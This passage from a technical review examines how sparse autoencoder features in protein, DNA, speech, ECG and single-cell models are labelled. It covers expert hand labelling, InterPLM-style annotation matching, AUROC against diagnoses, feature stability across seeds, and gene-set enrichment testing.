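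Experts misread heart traces fairly often, however. In 2020 Cook and colleagues published a systematic review in *JAMA Internal Medicine* covering 78 studies and more than 10,000 participants. NEJM Journal Watch gives these pooled figures for the accuracy of electrocardiogram interpretation:

| Readers | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Medical students | 42% |
| Residents | 56% |
| Practising physicians | 69% |
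| Cardiologists and cardiology fellows | 75% |

Training helped, but median accuracy afterwards was only 67%. Results also varied between studies. *Impact of automatic acquisition of key clinical information*, a study of how background information affects readings, cites a range of 4% to 95% from the same review.

Experts also disagree with each other. *Deep learning-based analysis of 12-lead electrocardiograms in school-age children* reports that three physicians initially gave the same interpretation for 222 recordings, or 71%, and differed on the other 88. The most common omission was an ST-T abnormality, a change in the part of the trace that follows the main spike. At least one physician missed it in 34 of the 88 recordings, and at least one wrongly reported it in 16. At least one missed a complete right bundle branch block, a fault in the heart's electrical conduction, in only two.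 Some of that difference may reflect how common each finding was.

These figures don't translate directly into error rates for feature labels. An expert making a diagnosis chooses from an established list, based on one recording. Someone labelling a feature sees many recordings side by side, which makes a shared shape easier to spot, but has no list to choose from and no guarantee that the feature matches any medical category. The figures are still a reason to have more than one expert label each feature and to report how often the experts agree.

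What experts know about a patient can also affect how they read a trace. In *Impact of automatic acquisition of key clinical information*, three cardiologists interpreted 52 electrocardiograms without any clinical information, then changed some of their interpretations when they reread them three weeks later with the patients' histories. The history is useful for diagnosis, but it can lead experts to mislabel features, because a model that received only the trace cannot have a feature for anything that appears only in the history. It is safer for experts to write labels from the trace alone and use the history afterwards to check what the feature is associated with.

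### What hand labelling costs

An expert who spends five minutes on each feature in a dictionary of 8,192 would need about 683 hours, or 17 working weeks of 40 hours. With three experts per feature, the total rises to 2,048 hours, roughly a year of full-time work. Five minutes allows only 15 seconds each for ten active and ten inactive examples, with no time left to write the label. This covers one dictionary for one layer of one model, and retraining the autoencoder would produce new features to label. For text, Paulo and colleagues could have a language model write a million labels for about $200.

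Judging a label takes less time than writing one, and some researchers have asked clinicians only to rate concepts that a model learned during training. Most published studies that read features by eye cover very few of them. Kalnāre's paper and thesis together describe nine features from a dictionary of more than 100, and the thesis presents its list as a selection of interesting ones. Liu and Xie's atlas has 12 features, from an autoencoder with 2,048 available for each patch.

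Case reports like these can show that at least one feature in the model has a recognisable trigger, provided that several separate recordings show the same peaks when the feature is active and comparison recordings do not. But we can't tell from nine examples, chosen because they looked good, whether nearly every feature in the dictionary has a clear label or almost none does.

Finding out which is the case would take much less time than labelling every feature. An expert could label 100 features drawn at random, then use each label to predict which unseen recordings activate the feature. If half of the labels passed, the 95% margin of error on that share would be about 10 percentage points. Writing the labels would take a little over eight hours, and making the predictions might take as long. Neither Kalnāre and colleagues nor Liu and Xie report such a test.

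## Matching features to annotations at each position in proteins, DNA and speech

Hand labelling is slow because an expert has to work out from plots what a feature's examples have in common. For proteins, curators have already done much of that work. Swiss-Prot, a database of reviewed protein records, lists which amino acids in a protein form a binding site, a helix or a zinc finger. Amino acids are also a protein model's tokens, so every feature has an activation at each position the curators marked. A program can compare the activations with the annotations, without a person or language model having to interpret the examples. If a feature is active almost only inside zinc fingers, the program labels it "zinc finger".

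### How InterPLM scores a match

In *InterPLM*, Simon and Zou (2024) developed a version of this comparison that later work on proteins and DNA has reused. They studied the smallest ESM-2 protein model, which has 8 million parameters and six layers and represents each amino acid as 320 numbers. For each layer, they trained sparse autoencoders with 10,240 features on five million protein sequences.

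Activation sizes differ between features, so Simon and Zou first rescaled them. They ran 50,000 Swiss-Prot proteins through the model and divided each feature's activations by the largest value it reached, so that every feature ranges from 0 to 1. They then counted a feature as active wherever its rescaled activation exceeded a threshold, and tried thresholds of 0, 0.15, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.8. Some features activate weakly in many places but strongly on only one kind of site, and a high threshold keeps only the strong activations.

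The next step compares each feature with each annotated concept. A residue is one amino acid in the chain, and a domain is a part of a protein with its own structure or function, often hundreds of residues long. Simon and Zou calculate precision over residues but recall over domains:

$$P = \frac{\text{active residues inside the annotation}}{\text{all active residues}}$$

$$R = \frac{\text{annotated domains with at least one active residue}}{\text{all annotated domains}}$$

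$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Suppose a feature is active on 200 residues, and 180 of them lie inside annotated kinase domains. Its precision is 0.9. The proteins contain 60 kinase domains, and the feature is active somewhere in 45 of them, so its recall is 0.75. This gives

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 0.9 \times 0.75}{0.9 + 0.75} \approx 0.82$$

If recall also counted residues, the same feature would look useless. At 250 residues each, the 60 domains contain 15,000 residues, and the feature is active on 180 of them. Recall would be 0.012 and F1 about 0.02.

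Simon and Zou encountered this problem with a feature that is active on two conserved positions in tyrosine recombinases, a family of enzymes that cut and rejoin DNA. In the test proteins, the feature was active in all 45 tyrosine recombinase domains and nowhere else. Its recall was 0.011 when counted by residue and 1 when counted by domain.

However, a label can get a high domain-level score even when it is too broad. "Tyrosine recombinase domain" gets a perfect F1 for this feature, but someone using the label to predict activations would expect activity on hundreds of residues and find it on two. The score shows that the feature occurs in every such domain and nowhere else, but not which property of those two residues it detects, so the match is better read as "something inside a tyrosine recombinase domain".

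For each pair of a feature and a concept, Simon and Zou keep the threshold with the highest F1. With 10,240 features, 433 concepts and five thresholds, that is about 22 million comparisons per layer, and some will score well by chance. They therefore split the proteins into two halves of 25,000 and count a pair as a match only if its F1 is above 0.5 in both.

Even a confirmed match can be loose. A feature that is active in every domain of some type can pass with a precision just above one third, so almost two thirds of its active residues can lie outside those domains. The second half is not fully independent of the first, because Simon and Zou describe no step that keeps related proteins on the same side of the split. A feature that responds to one enzyme family will do well in both halves if both contain close relatives. The split protects against chance matches, but it is a weaker test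 of whether a match holds for proteins unlike those in the sample.

### Features, neurons and shuffled weights

Simon and Zou ran the same test on the model's own neurons. As a control, they also shuffled the values within each of the model's weight matrices, trained new autoencoders on the shuffled model and repeated the procedure. The table gives the highest counts for any layer.

| What they tested | Number per layer | Matches with F1 above 0.5 | Different concepts matched |
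|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder features | 10,240 | 2,548 | 143 |
| Neurons | 320 | 46 | 15 |
| Features of the shuffled model | 10,240 | 0 | 0 |

There are 32 times as many features as neurons, so the gap between 2,548 and 46 is much smaller when expressed as shares. At most 25% of features match a concept, compared with 14% of neurons. The true share for features is probably lower, since the paper also reports that Swiss-Prot concepts label fewer than 20% of features in every layer. The 25% and 20% figures may differ because the methods section counts pairs of a feature and a concept, so a feature that matches two concepts would count twice.

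The neurons may also have been at a disadvantage because Simon and Zou rescaled each one so that its lowest value became 0 and its highest became 1. A neuron that responds to a concept by going strongly negative would never count as active on it.

The number of different concepts matched is better evidence for features, because it does not rise when the same concept is found many times. A large dictionary alone does not produce these matches, since the shuffled model offered just as many candidates and none of them matched a Swiss-Prot concept. The shuffled result is also evidence against the possibility that features scored well through random activity on common concepts. If a concept covered 40% of all residues in long stretches, a feature active at random would have a precision of 0.4, a recall close to 1 and an F1 of about 0.57. If any concept on the list had been common enough for random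 activity to match it, the shuffled model would probably have matched it too.

Hundreds of the shuffled model's features matched individual amino acids. Even a network with scrambled weights usually gives glycine and leucine different vectors, and an autoencoder can pick up that difference. A feature labelled "glycine" may therefore reflect the input more than anything the model learned. The same control would be useful for other signals, where a feature for "high value" or "rising" could well appear in a shuffled model too.

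### The text behind InterPLM's written labels

Since most features matched nothing in Swiss-Prot, Simon and Zou used a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to write labels in a separate step. For each of 1,200 randomly selected features, Claude received a table of about 40 proteins with their Swiss-Prot records, including each protein's name, genes, organism and family, a prose description of its function, and its annotated sites. The table also gave the feature's highest activation in each protein, the positions where it was active and the amino acids at those positions. Later work on protein features has used GPT-5 for a similar task.

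Claude wrote a description of the feature and a one-sentence summary. In a second call, it used the description and the records of other proteins to predict the feature's highest activation in each. The median correlation with the real values was 0.72. One of the highest correlations, 0.98, was for a feature that Claude described as active on the Nudix box, a conserved motif in the Nudix hydrolase family of enzymes.

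This describe-and-predict test is easier than the original one for text. Claude predicts one number per protein, so a label that names the right family can score well even if it is wrong about the residues. The records also name the family, so Claude can easily recognise a Nudix hydrolase. Simon and Zou do not report how well Claude predicts from the same records with another feature's description, so it is unclear how much of the 0.72 comes from the labels. They also left out features for which they could not find 20 proteins with high activations, and those may be harder to describe.

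Claude's written labels can also describe some features that have no match in Swiss-Prot. One such feature is active in glycosyltransferases, enzymes that attach sugars to other molecules. Claude described it as active where these enzymes bind the sugar, and predictions from that description correlated with the feature's activations at 0.80. How well a feature matched Swiss-Prot had almost no relation to how accurately Claude predicted its activations (r = 0.11), so a feature without a match is not necessarily hard to describe.

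### A larger protein model matches more concepts

Parsan, Yang and Yang (2025), in *Towards Interpretable Protein Structure Prediction with Sparse Autoencoders*, applied InterPLM's scoring to the 3-billion-parameter ESM-2 model, whose internal representations are used by the structure predictor ESMFold. They compared it with the 8-million-parameter model on 476 concepts and almost 31 million amino acids. Each dictionary had 20,480 features, with 100 active per amino acid. They used TopK autoencoders and Matryoshka autoencoders, which train nested groups of features so that the first groups have to capture the broadest patterns.

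On the larger model, both kinds matched 233 concepts, or 48.9%. On the smaller one, the Matryoshka version matched 72 and the TopK version 95. The gap varied with the type of concept:

| Type of concept | Number | Matched in the 3-billion model | Matched in the 8-million model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domains | 256 | 193–195 | 50–72 |
| Regions of interest | 55 | 19–20 | 10–13 |
| Short motifs | 37 | 5–6 | 2–3 |
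| Zinc fingers | 15 | 5 | 2 |

Model size may explain only part of the gap. The smaller model's autoencoders used 100 active features for vectors of only 320 numbers, which may have left them too unconstrained to find meaningful directions. InterPLM's dictionaries matched up to 143 of 433 concepts, or 33%, in the same small model. The comparison is inexact because the two lists of concepts differ, and because Simon and Zou trained 20 autoencoders per layer and kept the one that matched concepts best. Even so, the small model's results clearly depend on the autoencoder, and the 3-billion-parameter model's lead over InterPLM's best result is only about half its lead over the small model in the direct comparison. Parsan and colleagues note that they tested only two model sizes and that retraining an autoencoder can produce different features.

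A dictionary can match many concepts and still leave most of its features unlabelled. The Matryoshka dictionary for the larger model has at least one feature for about half of the concepts, but it produced only 2,677 matching pairs. Even if every pair involved a different feature, 87% of the features would have no label.

Short motifs scored poorly in both models, possibly because precision is calculated per residue. If a feature is active on a four-residue motif and on the four residues on each side of it, its precision is one third. The same eight extra residues around a 250-residue domain would barely lower precision.

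### DNA features and genome annotations

Genomes also have position-by-position annotations, such as where genes begin and end. *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable Structure in Small Gene Language Models* (2025) applies InterPLM's measures almost unchanged to HyenaDNA, a small model that reads DNA one letter at a time. It counts a feature as active above 0.15 and uses annotations of binding sites along human chromosome 14 for transcription factors, the proteins that switch genes on and off. The annotations come from JASPAR, a catalogue of binding motifs, and mark places where the sequence resembles a known motif. A match therefore shows that the feature follows the motif, but not whether a protein binds there in a cell.

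The best-known DNA features come from the foundation model Evo 2. *Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (2026) reports that the model was trained on 9 trillion base pairs. Its developers trained a dictionary of 32,768 features on one layer of the 7-billion-parameter version. They started with a concept and looked for the feature that best separates annotated from unannotated stretches, rather than scoring every feature against every concept.

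For genes in the human genome, they compared features with exons, the stretches that the cell keeps when it edits a gene's message, and introns, the stretches it cuts out. They ranked features by

$$S = \sum_i f_i\,(4m_i - 3)$$

where $f_i$ is the activation at base $i$, and $m_i$ is 1 inside the annotation and 0 outside. Activation inside adds its own value to the score, and activation outside subtracts three times its value. The score is positive only if more than three quarters of the total activation lies inside. The developers inspected the leading candidates by eye and chose one feature each for coding regions, introns, exon starts and exon ends. They then measured precision, recall and F1 on 1,000 human genes.

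That test makes the result for exon starts look better than it should, because the developers defined the "start" as an exon's first 25 bases based on where the feature tends to be active. If the same data determine both the definition and the score, F1 partly measures how well the definition was fitted. Choosing the width on one set of genes and calculating F1 on another would avoid this.

This kind of search finds a good feature for a concept if one exists, but unlike InterPLM's, it does not show how many of the 32,768 features have a label. For some features, Evo 2's developers also started from the feature instead of the concept. They cut out 31-base windows around each place where the feature was active in human promoters, the regions just before genes, and counted which letters were common at each position. They then compared these patterns with a catalogue of transcription factor motifs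 and found close matches. Because DNA has only four letters, the patterns are readable even without the catalogue.

### The prophage feature on new genomes

Evo 2's developers selected the model's feature 19746 because it was more active than any other in prophages, which are viral genomes that have become part of a bacterium's DNA. They took the prophage positions from geNomad, a program that detects viral sequences, in 100 randomly chosen genomes. The feature is also active on CRISPR spacers, which were not among the annotations used to select it. These spacers are short pieces of viral DNA that bacteria store between repeated sequences as a record of past infections.

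That seemed to support the label, since spacers also come from viruses, but at least at these sites, the feature depends more on the surrounding repeats than on viral DNA. When the developers scrambled the spacers, the feature stayed active in the same places. When they replaced the repeats with varying scrambled sequences, the pattern disappeared. The label "prophage" is at best incomplete, and the annotations alone would not have shown this.

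*LAMBDA* (Lindsey, Pershing and colleagues, 2026) tested the same feature on 80 bacterial genomes with 386 verified prophages. In some genomes, the feature was active in the prophages and nearly silent elsewhere. In others, it was noisily active throughout or active in scattered places unrelated to prophages. Lindsey and colleagues smoothed the activations, merged nearby regions, and then measured the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect detection and 0 for chance.

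| Detector | Score |
|---|---|
| Feature 19746 alone | 0.636 |
| A classifier trained on Evo 2's internal activity | 0.680 |
| geNomad | About 0.79 |

A single feature not trained for this task performs almost as well as a classifier built for it, so the label captures something real. However, the average hides large differences between genomes. A researcher who looked at only a few genomes could have concluded that the feature detects prophages extremely well or hardly at all.

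Not all work with Evo 2's features tests them on sequences that played no part in choosing them. *Screening of Biosecurity Features in Metagenomic Data with Evo 2 Probes* (2026) looks for features that are more active in annotated regions of interest and treats them as candidates that may encode the annotated element, which is a reasonable description until they have been tested in this way.

### Speech features and phonemes

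For speech, the natural annotations are phonemes, the sounds that make up words. Given a recording and its transcript, a program called a forced aligner estimates when each phoneme begins and ends. *AudioSAE* (Aparin, Sadekova and colleagues, 2026) used such alignments to label features in two speech encoders, Whisper and HuBERT. Its dictionaries had 6,144 features per layer, with about 50 active in each frame of sound.

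They gave a feature a phoneme label if that phoneme accounted for more than half of the aligned frames in which the feature was active. This rule requires precision above 0.5 but sets no minimum recall, so a feature that responds to one speaker's "a" in a few words can get the same label as one that responds to every "a". To test the labels in the last layer of each model, they counted a frame as correct if at least one active feature had the label of the phoneme being spoken. Accuracy was 0.92 for Whisper and 0.89 for HuBERT.

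The rule is so lenient that these figures are hard to interpret. Suppose 50 features are active in a frame and each carries one of 40 phoneme labels at random. The probability that at least one label is right is

$$1 - \left(\tfrac{39}{40}\right)^{50} \approx 0.72$$

In practice fewer features may count, because many have no phoneme label and Aparin and colleagues apply an activation threshold. But the example shows that 0.92 could be well above chance or only moderately above it. Shuffling the labels among the features and repeating the test would show which, as would requiring the most active labelled feature to have the correct label.

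Another of their experiments suggests that phonemes do not correspond neatly to single features. Using recordings of people saying the letters of the alphabet, they removed features one after another, starting with those that best distinguished "A" from other vowels. They had to remove 1,152 features, about 19% of the dictionary, before "A" was almost unrecognisable. Recognition of the other vowels stayed good until they had removed more than 27%. Some features matter more for "A" than for other vowels, but the information about "A" is spread over hundreds of features. A phoneme label on one of these features probably describes only a small part of what the model represents about that sound.

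Aparin and colleagues also tried labelling features with automatic captions. An audio captioning model described short clips assembled from a feature's active frames, and GPT-4o mini combined the descriptions into a label. A feature that responds to the sound "ba" was labelled "a man is speaking". Phoneme alignments work much better for such a feature, because the captioning model was trained mainly on music and environmental sounds. But the captions helped identify features for ringing alarms and birdsong, sounds that were missing from the datasets' annotations.

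### Features with no match

Annotation matching can only find concepts that people have catalogued, and some catalogues are small. *MotifAE Reveals Functional Sequence Patterns from Protein Language Model* reports that the main database of short protein motifs contained only about 350 entries in 2025, because establishing each one takes laborious experiments. A model trained on millions of proteins could easily have features for patterns missing from the database.

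An unmatched feature may therefore be a discovery, an artefact of the autoencoder or a fragment of something larger. In *From Mechanistic Interpretability to Mechanistic Biology*, Adams and colleagues (2025) treat a feature as a hypothesis about an unknown mechanism if it helps to predict a protein's properties but has no known function. This filter is sensible because a useless fragment is less likely to predict anything. However, a feature can also predict a property by marking a group of related proteins that share it.

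*Mechanistic interpretability of fine-tuned protein language models for nanobody thermostability prediction* found features associated with a high melting temperature in nanobodies, which are small antibody fragments. Some were active on residues and bonds already known to stabilise the molecule. Others were active on residues that nobody had characterised, which makes them candidates for laboratory tests. Interpreting the features still depended heavily on experts, so those that might be new have to be labelled by hand.

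Repeating the training is an easier way to sort unmatched features. Aparin and colleagues trained two autoencoders on the same activity with different random starting points and looked for features that were active on nearly the same inputs. They found such counterparts for 3,164 of the 6,144 features in HuBERT's last layer, but only 419 in its first. A feature that appears in both runs may still be meaningless to a person, but it is less likely to be an accident of one run and so is more worth an expert's time.

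Gaps in the annotations also make good features look worse than they are. Simon and Zou found a feature that responds to a particular amino acid in the Nudix box motif. It was strongly active in one protein for which Swiss-Prot lists no Nudix motif, so the comparison counted this as an error, but another database, InterPro, does list one. A second feature pointed to a protein with a missing annotation for a domain found in protein-cutting enzymes, and InterPro again confirmed that the protein contains it.

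Some false positives are missing annotations, but many more are sequences closely related to the concept, which the detector fails to tell apart from it. Lindsey and colleagues manually reviewed 305 regions that at least two detection methods had flagged as prophages but that the reference annotations did not include. They judged 22 to be likely prophages and 92 to be possible ones. The remaining 191 showed only weak signs of a virus, looked like other kinds of mobile DNA, or were unlikely to be viral. These regions came from a range of DNA models and not from a single feature, so they give only a rough idea of the proportions.

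### One concept, many features

The 2,548 matches in InterPLM cover at most 143 concepts, or about 18 matches per concept. Features with the same label can respond to different things. Simon and Zou examined three that matched the beta barrel of TonB-dependent receptors, a barrel-shaped structure that helps bacteria take in nutrients. Their F1 scores were 0.998, 0.793 and 0.611. The first is specific to these receptors. The other two respond to beta barrels in general and have the narrower label because it was the closest match on the list.

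If the third feature was active in nearly every one of these receptors, its F1 of 0.611 implies a precision of about 0.44, so more than half of its active residues were outside them. Reporting precision and recall separately would help readers see when a label is too narrow, because low precision with high recall suggests that the feature represents a broader concept. The next step would be to check which other annotations cover the remaining activity.

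Three features respond to kinases, enzymes that attach phosphate groups to other molecules, but each is active at a slightly different place around the catalytic loop, where the reaction happens. The label "kinase domain" fits all three, so it doesn't distinguish them. Combining the annotation with the position inside the domain would give better labels, such as "the helix and sheet just before the catalytic loop". ProtSAE avoids some of this splitting of one concept across several features by tying features to chosen concepts during training.

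Laboratory measurements can check feature labels without relying on the catalogue's wording. *Decoding Loss-of-Function Variants with Sparse Concept Features of ESM-2* starts with features matched to annotations such as "kinase domain" or "ATP binding site" and examines mutations that change a single amino acid. Proteins lost more function in experiments when a mutation pushed such a feature below its normal activation at more positions. The autoencoders were trained without those experimental results, so the features carry information about whether a protein works. This supports the matched features as a group more than any particular label, because a damaging mutation may disturb many features at once.

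The method also requires annotations at each position. Proteins, genomes and transcribed speech have many, but a heart trace in a hospital archive usually comes with a diagnosis for the whole recording and no marks on the individual waves.

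## Matching features to labels of whole recordings and to gene sets

A diagnosis is one label for a whole ECG recording, while a feature has an activation for every token. A ten-second recording with separate patches for each lead has 1,200 activations per feature. To compare a feature with a diagnosis, researchers first have to reduce the feature's activations to one number per recording.

### Maximum or mean

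This step, called pooling, usually takes the maximum or the mean, and the choice can reverse a result. Suppose a feature responds to premature heartbeats. In a recording with one premature beat, its activation is 6 in one patch of each of the 12 leads and 0 everywhere else, so the maximum is 6 and the mean is 0.06. In a normal recording, its activation is 0.1 throughout, so the maximum and the mean are both 0.1. The recording with the premature beat therefore ranks higher by maximum but lower by mean. *CADENCE* (Duan, Al-Kindi and Naik, 2026) uses the maximum because many heart abnormalities last only a moment.

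A single accidental activation can determine the maximum. If a feature activates by accident on one token in a thousand, about 70% of recordings with 1,200 tokens will contain at least one of these activations, as will about 91% of recordings twice as long. Longer recordings would then seem more likely to show the condition. The mean is less sensitive to accidental activations and suits patterns that last, such as a persistently irregular rhythm.

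Pooling also discards the position of the activity, so a match with a diagnosis cannot show which part of the signal matters. Researchers can check where the maximum fell, and if a feature labelled with a conduction fault peaks on the flat stretch between beats, the label is doubtful. If the peak falls somewhere plausible, the diagnosis still cannot confirm that this part of the signal matters.

### Choosing a feature for each diagnosis

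The usual score is AUROC, the chance that a random recording with the diagnosis has a higher pooled activation than a random recording without it. With $n_+$ positive recordings, $n_-$ negative ones and pooled activations $a$,

$$\mathrm{AUROC} = \frac{1}{n_+ n_-}\sum_{i \in +}\;\sum_{j \in -}\Big(\mathbf{1}[a_i > a_j] + \tfrac12\,\mathbf{1}[a_i = a_j]\Big)$$

Suppose three patients with a condition have activations of 0, 2 and 5, and four people without it have 0, 0, 1 and 3. The patient has the higher activation in seven of the 12 pairs, and two pairs are tied. Each tie counts as half, so the AUROC is 8/12, or 0.67. Ties are common because sparse features are often at zero. A score well below 0.5 is also informative, since it means the feature is less active in people with the condition.

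Researchers calculate the AUROC for every feature and use the diagnosis as the label for the feature with the best score. Part of that score will be luck. With 30 positive and 3,000 negative recordings, the AUROC of a feature unrelated to the diagnosis varies around 0.5 with a standard deviation of about 0.053. Among 8,192 such features, the best would typically reach about 0.71 if the features are independent and a score below 0.5 counts as much as one equally far above it.

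Choosing the feature on one group of patients and reporting its AUROC on another avoids inflating the score. The split has to be by patient, because two recordings of the same heart resemble each other. *CADENCE* reports a mean AUROC of 0.88 for diagnoses, using the features that scored highest on the test recordings themselves, so this figure is probably somewhat too high.

### Rare conditions

AUROC does not depend on how common a condition is, which makes it easy to overrate a label for a rare one. Suppose 1% of recordings show a condition, and some threshold on a feature's activation catches 80% of them (its sensitivity) while correctly leaving out 85% of the others (its specificity). The share of flagged recordings that have the condition is

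$$\frac{0.80 \times 0.01}{0.80 \times 0.01 + 0.15 \times 0.99} \approx 0.051$$

In 10,000 recordings, the feature is active on 80 of the 100 labelled with the condition and on 1,485 of the 9,900 without that label. About 95% of the recordings it is active on therefore lack the label. Its AUROC would still be about 0.91 if the activations in both groups followed bell curves of equal width. For half of the recordings it is active on to have the label, with sensitivity still at 80%, specificity would have to rise from 85% to 99.2%.

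The feature is still informative, because the condition is five times as common among the flagged recordings as among all recordings. But predicting activations from the label would miss nearly all of them. The label may be too narrow, as it was for the beta-barrel features, and the 1,485 flagged recordings without the condition may share a broader abnormality.

### The disease or something that accompanies it

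A feature can also score well without responding to the disease. Suppose half of the recordings come from older patients, and a rare disease is four times as common among them as among younger patients. A feature that is active on every recording from an older patient and on no others would have an AUROC of about 0.65 for the disease. Comparing only patients of similar age would lower the AUROC to 0.5.

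Age is one of many possible confounders. Sicker patients may be recorded on different machines, take drugs that change the trace or have a pacemaker. Researchers can repeat the comparison within groups matched on such factors, but only where the factors were documented. Testing on held-out patients doesn't help, since the same confounders are usually present in that group. Testing on patients from a second hospital is better, at least for confounders that differ between hospitals.

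### Six heart-signal models compared

When the label of a recording is a number, such as heart rate, the same approach works with correlation in place of AUROC. Duan (2026), in *ECG-InterpBench*, used it to compare six heart-signal foundation models. Duan trained 450 autoencoders across the six models, covering five depths, five sizes and three random seeds for each. The autoencoders had from 768 to 24,576 features, with an average of 96 active. Their sizes could be the same for every model because all six models represent their input as vectors of 768 numbers.

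The benchmark separately reports reconstruction, access to clinical concepts through single features, and reproducibility. Reconstruction is the share of variation in the model's internal activity that the autoencoder recovers. To measure access, Duan took each of 49 measurements of the heart trace, chose the feature with the strongest correlation on 4,096 training recordings, and then measured that feature's correlation on recordings from other patients. Coverage is the share of measurements for which this second correlation was at least 0.20. Duan measured reproducibility by comparing the features found with different seeds.

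The table's reconstruction, correlation and coverage columns come from PTB-XL, a public collection of 21,799 recordings. The two stability columns come from a replication on 100,000 recordings from the hospital archive MIMIC-IV-ECG. All figures are averages over depths, sizes and seeds.

| Model | Reconstruction | Mean correlation of chosen features | Coverage | Stability of features | Stability of subspaces |
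|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HuBERT-ECG | 0.985 | 0.272 | 0.663 | 0.323 | 0.762 |
| ECG-JEPA | 0.972 | 0.351 | 0.772 | 0.340 | 0.748 |
| CSFM | 0.964 | 0.266 | 0.659 | 0.293 | 0.778 |
| ECG-FM | 0.940 | 0.331 | 0.788 | 0.378 | 0.702 |
| CARDIAC-FM | 0.936 | 0.331 | 0.806 | 0.366 | 0.718 |
| ST-MEM | 0.916 | 0.314 | 0.726 | 0.348 | 0.760 |

HuBERT-ECG has the best reconstruction but comes fifth in correlation. ECG-JEPA has the highest correlation, but CARDIAC-FM covers more of the measurements. On MIMIC-IV-ECG, where the test used only seven measurements, HuBERT-ECG again had the best reconstruction and ECG-JEPA the highest correlation, and ECG-JEPA also led in coverage. Choosing a model by how well its autoencoder reconstructs would therefore miss the one whose features are easiest to match with clinical measurements.

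The correlations are low in absolute terms. A correlation of 0.35 means that a feature accounts for about 12% of the variation in a measurement. Some measurements have higher correlations, and for ECG-JEPA four of the 49 reach 0.60. Heart rate and the duration of the main spike are among the easiest to match.

Duan also ran controls with dictionaries of 6,144 features, which make the results look weaker. Across the six models, the chosen features had mean correlations of 0.27 to 0.34, compared with 0.19 to 0.29 for directions chosen in the same way from random dictionaries. The random directions also covered 48% to 70% of the measurements, so most of the coverage in the table does not depend on what the autoencoder learned. In every model, the best of the 768 original dimensions did better than the best feature, with mean correlations of 0.30 to 0.42. This may be partly because a sparse feature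 is zero for many recordings, so it can't follow a quantity that varies in all of them. Predictions from all 768 dimensions together reached 0.65 to 0.77, so the models clearly represent these measurements, but mostly not in single features.

### When a feature disappears on retraining

The stability columns compare dictionaries that differ only in their random seed. Duan took up to 256 of the most active features from each dictionary and paired them with those from another seed. The stability score measures how closely the paired directions agreed, beyond what random pairing would give. Perfect agreement would score close to 1, and the models' scores ranged from 0.29 to 0.38. The method may understate stability somewhat, because a feature counts as poorly matched if its counterpart falls outside the other dictionary's 256.

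The subspaces spanned by the selected features agreed much better, at 0.70 to 0.78. Some of that overlap is expected by chance, since two random 256-dimensional subspaces of a 768-dimensional space overlap by about a third on the usual measure.

Features can change while the subspace stays the same because a subspace has many possible sets of axes. If one dictionary has four features, $w_1$ to $w_4$, at right angles to each other, another could span the same subspace with the direction $\tfrac12(w_1 + w_2 + w_3 + w_4)$ and three similar combinations with some signs reversed. The two sets contain the same information, yet no feature in one has a cosine similarity above 0.5 with any feature in the other. If $w_1$ had the label "wide main spike", the second dictionary would have no single feature for that label, because $w_1$ would be spread across all four of its features.

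The label would then describe one training run of the dictionary more than the heart-signal model. It might still predict that feature's activations accurately, but it would not be evidence that the model has a unit for wide spikes, and nobody could reuse it after retraining the dictionary.

A good score on a describe-and-predict test doesn't rule this out. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found that two dictionaries of 131,000 features for the language model Llama 3 8B shared only 30% of their features. In a smaller model, the label for a feature about formal and legal wording scored 0.91, although the closest feature under another seed was a different one, with a cosine similarity of 0.27. On average, though, features found under more seeds had better labels.

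The share of stable features depends heavily on the settings. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that about 64% of features were stable with 64 active features per token, 56% with 128 and almost none with 256. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 dictionaries on the same layer of GPT-2 and found that most features reappeared either in nearly every run or in almost none. Removing stable features damaged reconstruction and the model's predictions far more than removing four times as many unstable ones.

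Where only the subspace recurs, it may be better to label the group of features as a whole than to label each one.

### Testing a feature against gene sets

In single-cell models, the tokens are genes, so a feature's most active tokens form a list of gene names, such as CDK1, CDC20, DLGAP5 and PBK. Few people could say what these genes have in common, but biologists have compiled thousands of gene sets, each listing the genes involved in one process. The best-known collection is the Gene Ontology. Researchers can label a feature with the name of a set if the feature's top genes overlap with that set more than expected by chance.

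Suppose there are $N = 20{,}000$ genes, a set contains $K = 200$ of them, and a researcher takes a feature's top $n = 100$. Since 1% of all genes are in the set, the expected overlap is

$$\frac{nK}{N} = \frac{100 \times 200}{20{,}000} = 1$$

An overlap of ten genes is therefore a tenfold enrichment. The standard test, set out in *Dissecting complex transcriptional responses using pathway-level scores based on prior information*, uses the hypergeometric distribution to calculate how often a random list would overlap by at least $x$ genes:

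$$P(X \ge x) = \sum_{i=x}^{\min(n,K)} \frac{\binom{K}{i}\binom{N-K}{n-i}}{\binom{N}{n}}$$

The probability of an overlap of ten or more genes by chance is about 6 in 100 million. For four or more genes it is 0.018, which would look convincing if the researcher had tested only one set. But if the researcher tested 5,000 sets of this size, about 90 would overlap by four or more genes by chance.

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure corrects for this. It sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest rank $i$ for which

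$$p_{(i)} \le \frac{i}{m}\,\alpha$$

and accepts all results up to that rank. With $\alpha = 0.05$, it aims to keep the expected share of false results among those accepted to 5%. If only one of 5,000 sets is to pass, its p-value has to be at most 0.00001, which ten shared genes easily satisfy and four do not. Researchers need to fix the list of tests in advance. *What a Near-Perfect AUROC Does Not Show* (2026), a study of a blood test for sepsis, points out that dropping sets with little overlap before the correction would make the number of tests depend on the results.

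The choice of $N$ matters just as much. *Scalable context-dependent single-cell eQTL mapping reveals disease-relevant regulatory variation beyond static models* uses the 16,636 genes it tested as the background, because no other gene could have entered its lists. If the cells given to a model express only 5,000 genes, including all 200 in the set, the expected overlap is 4, so ten shared genes are only a 2.5-fold enrichment.

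### scFeatureLens

Schuster (2024), in *Can sparse autoencoders make sense of gene expression latent variable models?*, automated this kind of labelling in scFeatureLens, a tool built for models that represent a whole cell as one vector. Features in these models have no activations for individual genes, so the tool compares cells. For each feature, it takes the 1% of cells with the highest activation and up to 1,000 cells in which the feature is inactive. It then finds the genes whose predicted activity differs between the two groups and tests them against Gene Ontology terms that contain 20 to 500 genes. This takes about 30 seconds per feature.

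In multiDGD, a model tested on bone marrow cells, 82% of the 5,318 live features received at least one term. In Geneformer, a larger transformer, 75% of the 7,073 live features did.

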